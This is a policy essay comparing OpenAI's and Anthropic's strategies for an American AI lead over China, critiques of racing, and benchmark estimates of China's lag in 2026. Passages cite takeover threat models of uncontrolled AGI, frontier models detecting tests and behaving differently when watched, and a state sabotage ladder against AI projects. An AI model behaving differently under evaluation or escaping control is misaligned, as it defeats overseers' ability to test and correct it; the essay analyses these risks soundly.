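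Lehane wanted to move as many countries as possible into the top tier, Tier I. A government could qualify largely by promising to use AI in ways that gave its citizens more freedom. He suggested barring data centres in Tier I countries from doing military or intelligence work for human rights violators, but he proposed no procedure for demoting a government that broke its promise. He was strict about China, suggesting controls on more kinds of chips and on the components used to make them, and coordinated worldwide bans on Huawei's chips.

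Lehane asked the government to protect developers' ability to train on copyrighted work under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. If Chinese developers had unlimited data and American companies lost fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". This is hard to believe, because American companies would still have data. They would have to pay for licences and do without works whose owners refused, which would be expensive but unlikely to stop them competing.

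**Infrastructure.** He proposed tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees for data centres, along with faster environmental reviews. He also wanted a law to expand power lines and pipelines on the scale of the 1956 act that funded the interstate highways, because a new transmission line can take ten years or more.

Lehane wrote that federal agencies took 12 to 18 months to approve the security of a cloud service, while commercial customers took one to three. He wanted faster approvals, quicker security clearances for AI companies, and money for models trained on classified data.

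All five requests would save OpenAI money or bring it customers, though that does not make them wrong. Only the export rules would directly hold China back, while the others would help the United States develop AI faster.

### Democratic rails

Lehane often describes American AI as "democratic rails" that other countries can build on. In FOX Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, he compares the opportunity to 1944, when the United States set out to build the world's financial system on the dollar. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) makes the same comparison for a European audience.

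The argument depends on lock-in. Once a country's data centres run on American chips and its businesses have built products on American models, changing supplier is expensive. Each country that adopts the American system also makes it more useful to developers elsewhere. Chinese suppliers can lock customers in the same way, and OpenAI warns that authoritarian exporters are already building surveillance into the systems they sell. Selling early may therefore matter more than offering a slightly better model later.

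OpenAI's argument gives good reason to expect American influence to grow, but weaker reason to expect democracy to spread. Many autocracies have used the dollar for decades and remained autocracies, which casts doubt on Altman's claim that exporting AI also exports the values behind it. Their dependence on the dollar gave Washington leverage over them, and AI exports might do the same.

### The electricity gap

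By the autumn of 2025 OpenAI was warning that the United States might lose its lead for lack of electricity. On 27 October Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House about an "electron gap", reporting that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. According to OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), published the month before, total US capacity was 1,251 gigawatts, so China had added the equivalent of about a third of it in one year.

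Chips need power to run, and American developers can order them faster than utilities can supply electricity to new data centres. Transformers and other grid equipment often took more than two years to arrive, and one power line in the Midwest took 13 years to complete. Lehane had said in March that the United States was ahead in chips and talent while China was making rapid progress on energy. If China secured enough chips before the United States had enough power, the American advantage in compute could disappear.

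Lehane's percentages for electricity growth are inconsistent with his gigawatt figures. He writes that China accounted for more than half of global electricity growth and that the American share was "51 GW, or 12%". If 51 gigawatts were 12 per cent of the world's new capacity, the world would have added 425 gigawatts, which is less than China added alone. OpenAI had earlier taken the percentages from the International Energy Agency and the gigawatts from American government data, so the two sets of figures probably measure different things.

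Most of the gap in capacity has little to do with AI. OpenAI committed to 10 gigawatts for its American data centres, about a fifth of the capacity the United States added in 2024. The developers struggle to get that much power to particular sites within a year or two, a problem the United States could solve without matching China's total.

Lehane nevertheless asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, roughly double the 2024 figure, to cover AI, ordinary demand and the replacement of old plants. He wanted to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres, AI servers and grid equipment. He also proposed loans for manufacturers, faster permits, and a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium, rare earths and chipmaking materials. In September OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips.

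### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offered to help governments build data centres at home, adapt ChatGPT for their citizens, and set up a national fund for start-ups (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partners would invest in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI runs with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase. That August, OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) added the company's new open-weight models to the offer.

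OpenAI also set terms for offering its AI abroad. In its security principles for the programme, it promised to keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in the United States, control who had access to its models, and assess the risks of each new model before deploying it abroad. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explained how far OpenAI would adapt ChatGPT to local law and culture. A national version could change the language and tone but not the balance of facts, and it would have to tell users when the law had required it to leave something out. OpenAI also said it would not let anyone use its models for persecution or mass surveillance.

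The first partner in the programme, which OpenAI described as "rooted in democratic values", was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirates would also invest in Stargate's American sites and become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide.

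The project fits OpenAI's own definition of democratic AI poorly. Emirati residents do gain a useful tool. But according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the project. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster would be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. OpenAI's announcement set no limits on how the government could use those models.

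The ban on mass surveillance came later and applies only to OpenAI's models. To enforce it, the company would have to detect abuse by a government whose business it wants, and be willing to act. The commercial ties are growing. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had new agreements with the government, state investors and energy companies, and that funds in the region were discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

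In its principles for national security work, OpenAI concedes that giving "any government" powerful AI risks concentrating power. Its answer is to strengthen the democratic institutions that oversee governments, but such institutions barely exist in the United Arab Emirates.

Washington won a substantial concession from the Emirates, which agreed to cut their AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a rich state would otherwise have bought Chinese systems, and that an American supplier has at least some influence over how its products are used. But this is an argument for winning an ally away from China, so "American AI" would be a more honest name for the export than "democratic AI".

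The project also shows that data centres built abroad can be vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and in April Iran's armed forces threatened the Stargate site by name. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that officials now expected to spread the rest of the five-gigawatt campus across the country and might put some of it underground. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

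### The change of tone in 2026

On 13 May 2026, the day before Anthropic published its two scenarios for 2028, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), he compares the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and works to prevent the spread of weapons. The body could begin by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with similar institutes abroad. White House officials had indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

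Lehane had called the contest zero-sum sixteen months earlier, but the idea was less of a reversal than it sounded. Altman's 2024 article had already suggested an agency of this kind, a network of safety institutes, and talks with China. Lehane now said explicitly that China could join, and he wanted the United States to use its lead to get the agency started.

OpenAI changed its position on domestic regulation more. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) backed state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It asked Congress to require federal testing of the most capable models and to make monitoring progress towards recursive self-improvement a priority. It still wanted federal law to override state rules on the same risks, but only after Congress had passed a comprehensive framework. In 2025 it had offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state rules.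 The agenda mentions neither China nor export controls, but later that year Lehane was still writing about how the United States could win "the AI era".

When Amodei called for pacing in September, OpenAI and Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement differently and wanted different things from government. In its June agenda, OpenAI had asked the government to monitor such progress, while Amodei wanted the government to help limit its speed.

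Altman has separately criticised the idea of a few powerful companies controlling AI. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* says that people took his remarks as a reference to Amodei, and that he also worries about AI escaping human control. His criticism would apply to a pacing agreement that the leading developers wrote for themselves. It applies less strongly to limits set by an elected legislature, which Amodei also wants, and it does not settle whether development should slow down.

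### How the two strategies differ

OpenAI relies more on building and exporting, and Anthropic more on denying chips to China, but their positions overlap. OpenAI supported strict chip controls on China in 2025, and Anthropic supports exporting American AI. Just Security, a law and policy site, found that submissions on the AI Action Plan from companies, think tanks and others converged on infrastructure and energy, federal pre-emption and export controls.

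The two plans have different weaknesses. Anthropic's would probably fail if China obtained enough advanced chips, because the lead Anthropic hopes for depends on denying China those chips. OpenAI's could survive a much smaller lead in models if most of the world had already built on American systems. It would be more at risk if the United States could not build enough data centres, or if other countries preferred cheaper Chinese models.

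The companies would also use a lead differently. Amodei wants to use part of it for safety work. OpenAI's main strategy papers from 2024 and 2025 treat it as a source of growth and influence, and in May 2026 Lehane proposed using it to set up an international body. OpenAI could pursue all of these aims without slowing down. It supports safety testing, but these papers do not say that a lead over China would give developers time to be more careful.

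OpenAI mostly needs governments to provide money, permits and permission to sell. Congress would have to pass the tax credits and override state laws, regulators would have to approve power lines, the Commerce Department would have to license chip exports, and foreign governments would have to invest. Anthropic needs more policing by Washington and its allies, and since September it has also wanted legal limits on its own industry. OpenAI's requests are easier for politicians to support because most of them create construction jobs and export orders, while Anthropic's would require some of the world's richest companies to give up sales.

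Amodei and OpenAI would also admit different partners. The UAE would struggle to meet the conditions that Amodei set for coalition members in June 2026, but OpenAI had made the country the first member of its own programme a year earlier.

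## The case against seeking a decisive lead

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how democracies should get ahead in AI, but both are sure that a lead is very valuable. Some critics reply that nobody will be able to control what the winner builds. Others think a bid for dominance would cause the dangers used to justify it. Still others say that American companies persuaded the United States to join a race that China was not running, and have benefited from it.

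### A race with no winner

Tegmark published *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's entente essay. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He argues as follows:

1. Developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
2. An AGI outside human control would probably overthrow every government, including the one whose companies built it.
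3. If the United States races to AGI, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.
4. Both countries therefore lose, whichever finishes first.

He calls this a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race at least ends up better off than the loser.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Tegmark, whose group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, thinks that most of what companies call alignment only trains language models not to say harmful things. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal Nazi views. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, software tools and other programs, and he considers research on controlling such combinations extremely primitive. He challenged readers to produce an actual plan. He does not believe companies that say they have one but are keeping it from competitors, because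 a company that lost the race would much prefer the winner's AI to be under control and so has reason to share its plan.

Researchers have since proposed many methods, but experts still disagree about the premise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently when they do, which makes good test results less reassuring.

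Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Developers of anything more dangerous would first have to prove quantitatively that it is safe. Regulators already expect a jet engine to have a less than 0.0001 per cent chance of failing per hour of flight, and he wants similar guarantees for AGI. He thinks Washington and the Chinese Communist Party could start without a treaty. Neither gains by letting a domestic company build something that would overthrow it, so each should forbid this at home out of self-interest, and the two could then press other countries to do the same.

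The best reply is that a country that slows down alone leaves the decision to a less careful one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing, but one of its examples shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, if they build one. If they hold back, they see a 20 per cent chance that China builds one, which they consider just as disastrous, whether China loses control of it or uses it to dominate the United States. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, because it estimates a lower risk of disaster from building than from holding back.

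One commenter under *The Hopium Wars* went further, arguing that if Washington is confident China will press on regardless, racing could be the best American strategy even when an AI takeover is highly likely. If the risk of takeover is the same whoever builds the system, it does not affect the choice between racing and not racing. The conclusion changes if racing itself adds to the danger. If an unhurried Chinese project has a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster and a race has a 60 per cent chance, racing doubles the risk and gives the United States at most a 40 per cent chance of having powerful AI under its own control.

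The case also depends on how people weigh an AI catastrophe against dictatorship. Another commenter guessed that Amodei considers permanent authoritarianism much likelier than an AI catastrophe. Tegmark replied that this would still not justify building AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it, since both countries could keep improving controllable systems and rely on nuclear deterrence. A third person pointed out that the two risks are linked, because a human dictatorship can last only if humans stay in control. If the chance that humans keep control is 50 per cent, and the chance of lasting dictatorship if they do is 60 per cent, the overall chance of such a dictatorship is 30 per cent. People who agree about how dangerous dictators with AI would be can therefore still disagree about which danger comes first.

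Tegmark's alternative also has weaknesses. Self-interest restrains a government only if its leaders believe his first premise, and leaders who think it only might be true may prefer to gamble. A government could also enforce safety standards for consumer products while pursuing AGI in a secret military programme. One commenter thought better algorithms would make AGI so cheap within about ten years that a ban would have to cover home computers as well as large data centres, which no government would manage. Another observed that some people want to build a dangerous system to study it in a sealed laboratory, and that warnings only make them keener to have one before their enemies do. Tegmark also defines tool AI as controllable, which leaves open hard cases such as general-purpose assistants that work for hours on their own.

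If his premises are right, a six-year lead is no better than a six-week lead for a country that uses it to build AGI. But he doesn't object to a lead in chips or controllable AI, and a country with such a lead could stop short of AGI. Amodei wants a buffer for a similar purpose. They differ mainly over whether the leading country would stop, and how much it could learn about control while it waited.

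### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman were responding to proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, including one from a congressional commission in November 2024. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two beliefs that make racing attractive: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They then ask what else follows from these beliefs, without taking a position on how likely AI is to escape control.

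An advantage would be decisive only under two demanding conditions. The leap in military power would have to be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene while it was happening. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy American cities can refuse American terms. Critics argue that anyone who believes these conditions would be met should also expect three dangers.

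War comes first. If China's leaders share these beliefs, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival, and may judge a limited attack on data centres or chip factories less dangerous than letting it finish. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways round this:

- China does not realise what is at stake. In that case it is not racing, and the United States has no rival to beat.
- The United States hides the project. But construction, electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away.
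- China expects to win the race itself. That requires a close contest, with almost everything going into speed and no time left over for safety.

The rival's third option, attacking the leader, weakens Amodei's buffer argument the most, because a lead large enough to give the leader time also gives the rival a reason to attack. Chinese spies could erase the lead by stealing the model, but securing the model against theft would give Beijing more reason to use force.

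The second danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage requires very fast progress, probably through recursive self-improvement, which leaves little time to develop methods of control or test whether existing ones still work. Losing control would also be more dangerous, since a system that provides a decisive advantage could, by assumption, defeat the world's armies.

Third, the few people in charge of such a system could overpower their fellow citizens as easily as foreigners. Racing makes this more likely because the project would have to be quick and secret, and voters would have no say in it. Amodei shares this worry and has proposed legal safeguards. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a system this powerful could be compatible with liberal democracy at all.

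They conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it believed the other would. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, with the American figure first, are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

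If *p* is the chance that China holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even poor inspections would be enough. But the result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value rises from 2 to 9, the United States needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that China will hold back. If it rises above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and racing is better whatever China does.

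The best reply for supporters of a lead is that a government may firmly believe superintelligence would bring dominance while only half believing that it could escape control or provoke a war. Such a government will place a high value on winning alone, and Katzke and Futerman have not shown that this is irrational, because they leave open the probability of losing control. They also pass too quickly over whether China understands what is at stake. If it does not yet, Washington might want to finish before it does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued along similar lines in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would "[wake] up to AGI".

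Aschenbrenner also thought a healthy American lead would help safety, because the leader could use part of it for extra alignment work and then oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not attack beforehand or refuse to cooperate afterwards. They say he also assumes Washington would want such a regime, although they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

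The trap applies to a decisive lead. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and their argument does not count against being a few months ahead, selling more AI abroad or having better cyberdefences.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) started from the same fear of attack but drew a more hopeful conclusion. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies AI companies and the US military. They argued that rival states would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first.

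*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival would have good reason to sabotage the project whatever its likely outcome. If the leading state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dictate terms to everyone else. The paper's main concern is AI research that runs entirely without people. It describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work at 100 times human speed. Even if this only sped up overall progress tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and by the end other countries might be unable to catch up. A rival would therefore have to act before the project was complete.

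The threats would escalate in roughly this order:

1. Spies read a developer's internal messages and break into its employees' devices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly steal the model, corrupt its training data, or make chips fail more often, so that training produces a poor result.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or power plants, or delete code.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or the plants that power them.
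5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The leader could not easily protect itself. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the underground site during construction, and spies and hackers could still get in afterwards. For these reasons, they describe mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as the situation superpowers are already in, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy.

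Critics responded within weeks. Rendall and colleagues cite several, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. One difficulty is that nobody knows where the line is, because AI research becomes automated gradually, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear launch. A Chinese official could not tell from what Amodei and Lehane wrote about recursive self-improvement in September 2026 whether American companies had crossed the line. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree which projects are destabilising and which merely serve customers, and to spell out how each side would respond. That is sensible, but it requires agreement between rivals who have strong reasons to define "destabilising" differently.

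Poor visibility makes this worse. AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, as Rendall and colleagues observe, and specialists often misjudge them. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what is running inside. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that companies are easy to spy on, and that a state under threat of sabotage has a reason to accept inspections. They also suggest, though they admit the idea is speculative, that AI inspectors could examine the code and report whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets. For now, a government might have to rely on stolen messages when deciding whether to attack.

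The worst risk is escalation. To limit it, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to improve their cyberweapons so that they need not use missiles, to build data centres far from cities, and to make their readiness to sabotage common knowledge. They also like covert attacks, partly because training runs fail unpredictably anyway, so an attack can pass for an accident. This is in some tension with deterrence, because a government that blames a software fault for its failed training run does not learn that racing invites sabotage. If it does discover the attack, it may retaliate elsewhere.

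Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would carry out the threat in ordinary circumstances. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not work, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless. They are less sure what would happen if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Emirates in 2026 show that a state at war may attack such targets, but the Emirates, unlike China and the United States, has no nuclear weapons.

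So MAIM can't be relied on to keep the peace, and its threat is weakest early on, when an attack would do the least harm. It still counts against seeking dominance, because even a possible attack can deter a state. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty would fail without a threat of force behind it, while Katzke and Futerman believe leaders would need little enforcement once they understood the dangers.

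MAIM also threatens some leads that are not decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", but do not say how large. A lead of a few months would probably be safe, since China has tolerated one for some time. It is less clear whether the lead Anthropic hopes for in 2028, 12 to 24 months and growing, would be safe. American officials might intend it as a buffer, but Beijing would see only that China was falling further behind. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it had limited time to act, and cites a 2025 report that considered whether Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent.

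### Who gains from talk of a race

The third objection is that China is not racing the United States to AGI, that the people who claim it is are mostly American and often profit from the claim, and that making it may start the race. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that even talk of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely.

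Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, has become the best-known critic of the idea. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Elsewhere, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, he and Heeks attribute a similar story largely to securitisation, in which officials and commentators come to treat an issue as a matter of national security.

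Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used the idea of an AI race with China. It cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was "a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

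Some of the rewards are easy to see. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Wang, its chief executive, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Two months later he co-authored the paper arguing that an outright bid for dominance would invite sabotage. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

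Transformer's article provides strong evidence about lobbying but less conclusive evidence about motive. It draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources, and its author acknowledges that some people who talk of a race sincerely believe in it. The companies also disagree about what a race requires. Anthropic says that America must deny China chips to win, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. If the premise of a race can lead to both policies, it is of little help in choosing between them.

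Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's September plan to slow AI down. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks that the proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise any that got in its way. Anthropic was leading the industry and preparing to go public, and Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the offering. He is especially doubtful about outside evaluators with desks inside the company. Bank supervisors work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines, whereas evaluators who depend on an AI company for access, and perhaps for their next job, might end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop fraud at Enron.

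That is a good argument for giving evaluators legal backing, which Amodei's November outline for legislation would partly provide. It is less convincing as a general charge, because Anthropic gave up customers when it barred Chinese-owned companies and has since offered to delay a large training run by six weeks. But a speed limit on everyone would tend to keep the current leader ahead, so Karpf has reason to ask who should write it.

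Bauschard questions the underlying claim that a lead in models becomes power over other countries. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects could come to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that a better model does not produce drones, because people still have to mine the minerals, build the factories, generate the electricity, train the units and move everything to where the fighting is. He wants to know whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, defeats the other side's countermeasures, can be used on a large scale and survives the next model release. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

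Amodei could answer that millions of AI engineers would also speed up the factories, and they might. But his own earlier reasoning supports Bauschard's argument. In January 2025 he feared that if both countries had powerful AI, China's large industrial base might give it a commanding lead. If industry can decide the outcome when both countries have equally capable models, it can also make up for having a somewhat weaker model.

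The developers' best defence is that China competes whatever Americans say about it. Its government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Anthropic points to Chinese laboratories' efforts to get round export controls and copy American models, and OpenAI points to how fast China builds power stations. Even Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. The developers' warning can be true even if they profit from it. And a competitor that is only trying to keep up may still reach superintelligence a few months after the leader.

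This evidence shows that China is competing, but it is far from showing a national race to AGI. The power stations serve a whole economy, and Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer also finds no sign of Beijing gathering the country's compute into one project, as a serious state effort would require. Anthropic's evidence about distillation counts against the claim that China would keep up the same pace if American companies slowed down. If Chinese laboratories make much of their progress by copying American models, a slowdown would leave them with less to copy.

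Company self-interest is therefore no reason to give up a lead altogether. Bauschard himself thinks that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need enough AI to deter attack and defend themselves. A decisive lead is much harder to justify as deterrence or defense, because a country can defend itself without dominating others, and the strongest advocates of a decisive lead have offered little evidence that China is seeking one.

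## How far ahead the United States is

The developers' plans and the case against them both depend on the size of the American lead. During 2026 most analysts put the best Chinese models between three and nine months behind the best American ones. The gap narrowed in July, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and seems to have widened again in the autumn. The United States has a much larger lead in compute, with about seven times as much as China.

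### Measuring the lag

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into a single scale. Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese score and finding the last date when the best American score was no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Using data up to December 2025, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag was never shorter than four months and peaked at 14 in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. At the end of 2025 the lag was about eight months, because no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April.

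*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) used the index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, and found an average lag of four months since January. That is a reasonable guide to China's lag, since nearly all its leading models had been open-weight. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, a level the American frontier had passed five months earlier with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

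The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag that spring, of about eight months for DeepSeek V4. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and called it the most capable Chinese model so far in these fields. Developers had no access to two of the benchmarks, a semi-private set of reasoning puzzles and a software test that CAISI had built itself. Chan's estimate that April of "several months or more" is consistent with both figures.

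All these numbers are less precise than they look. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6's score an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. Taken alone, that range would put the model anywhere from eight months behind to not behind at all. The uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller, because some errors shift every model's score in the same direction, but it is still a matter of months.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

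DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Chinese developers then lost ground, as their best score on Epoch AI's index hardly moved between July and December 2025 while the best American score kept rising. They made up some of the distance in early 2026. The table gives each side's best scores from Epoch's data, rounded. Epoch has revised some of them by a point or two.

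| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1, 143 | DeepSeek R1, 139 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, 150 | Qwen3, 146 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154 | DeepSeek V3.2, 146 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159 | Kimi K2.6, 152 |

Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders had been taking comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, cited in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, thought the lag was now only weeks. More cautious readers of the same results gave longer estimates. The newsletter Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggested 3 to 5 months, down from a much-debated 6 to 9, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, said at least 4 and guessed 6.

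American companies then released a run of stronger models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, 15 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, released less than seven months earlier. By comparison, Epoch AI had measured an average rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

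The newest figures come from an index run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. On 8 December, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points. Much of that increase may come from changes to the test, because the current version gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks that a model must carry out by itself. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1. That probably reflects real American progress, though a single strong Chinese release could reverse the widening, as Kimi K3 did in July.

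### Why the estimates differ

Percentages are the least useful way to report the gap, because they depend on where the scale starts and how hard the tests are, and so give little indication of how long the follower will take to catch up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) puts the report's figure at 2.7 per cent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the preceding year and 6 per cent in June. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 per cent. Two months later the 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index was 28 per cent of the leader's score.

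The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark, and an analyst could honestly report a tie or a wide gap depending on which tests seem most important. Kimi K3 ranked first in the world on a test of front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, it scored about 39 per cent, far behind the best American models (The Decoder, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*). Moonshot published its own results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 19 wins over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Claude Fable 5.

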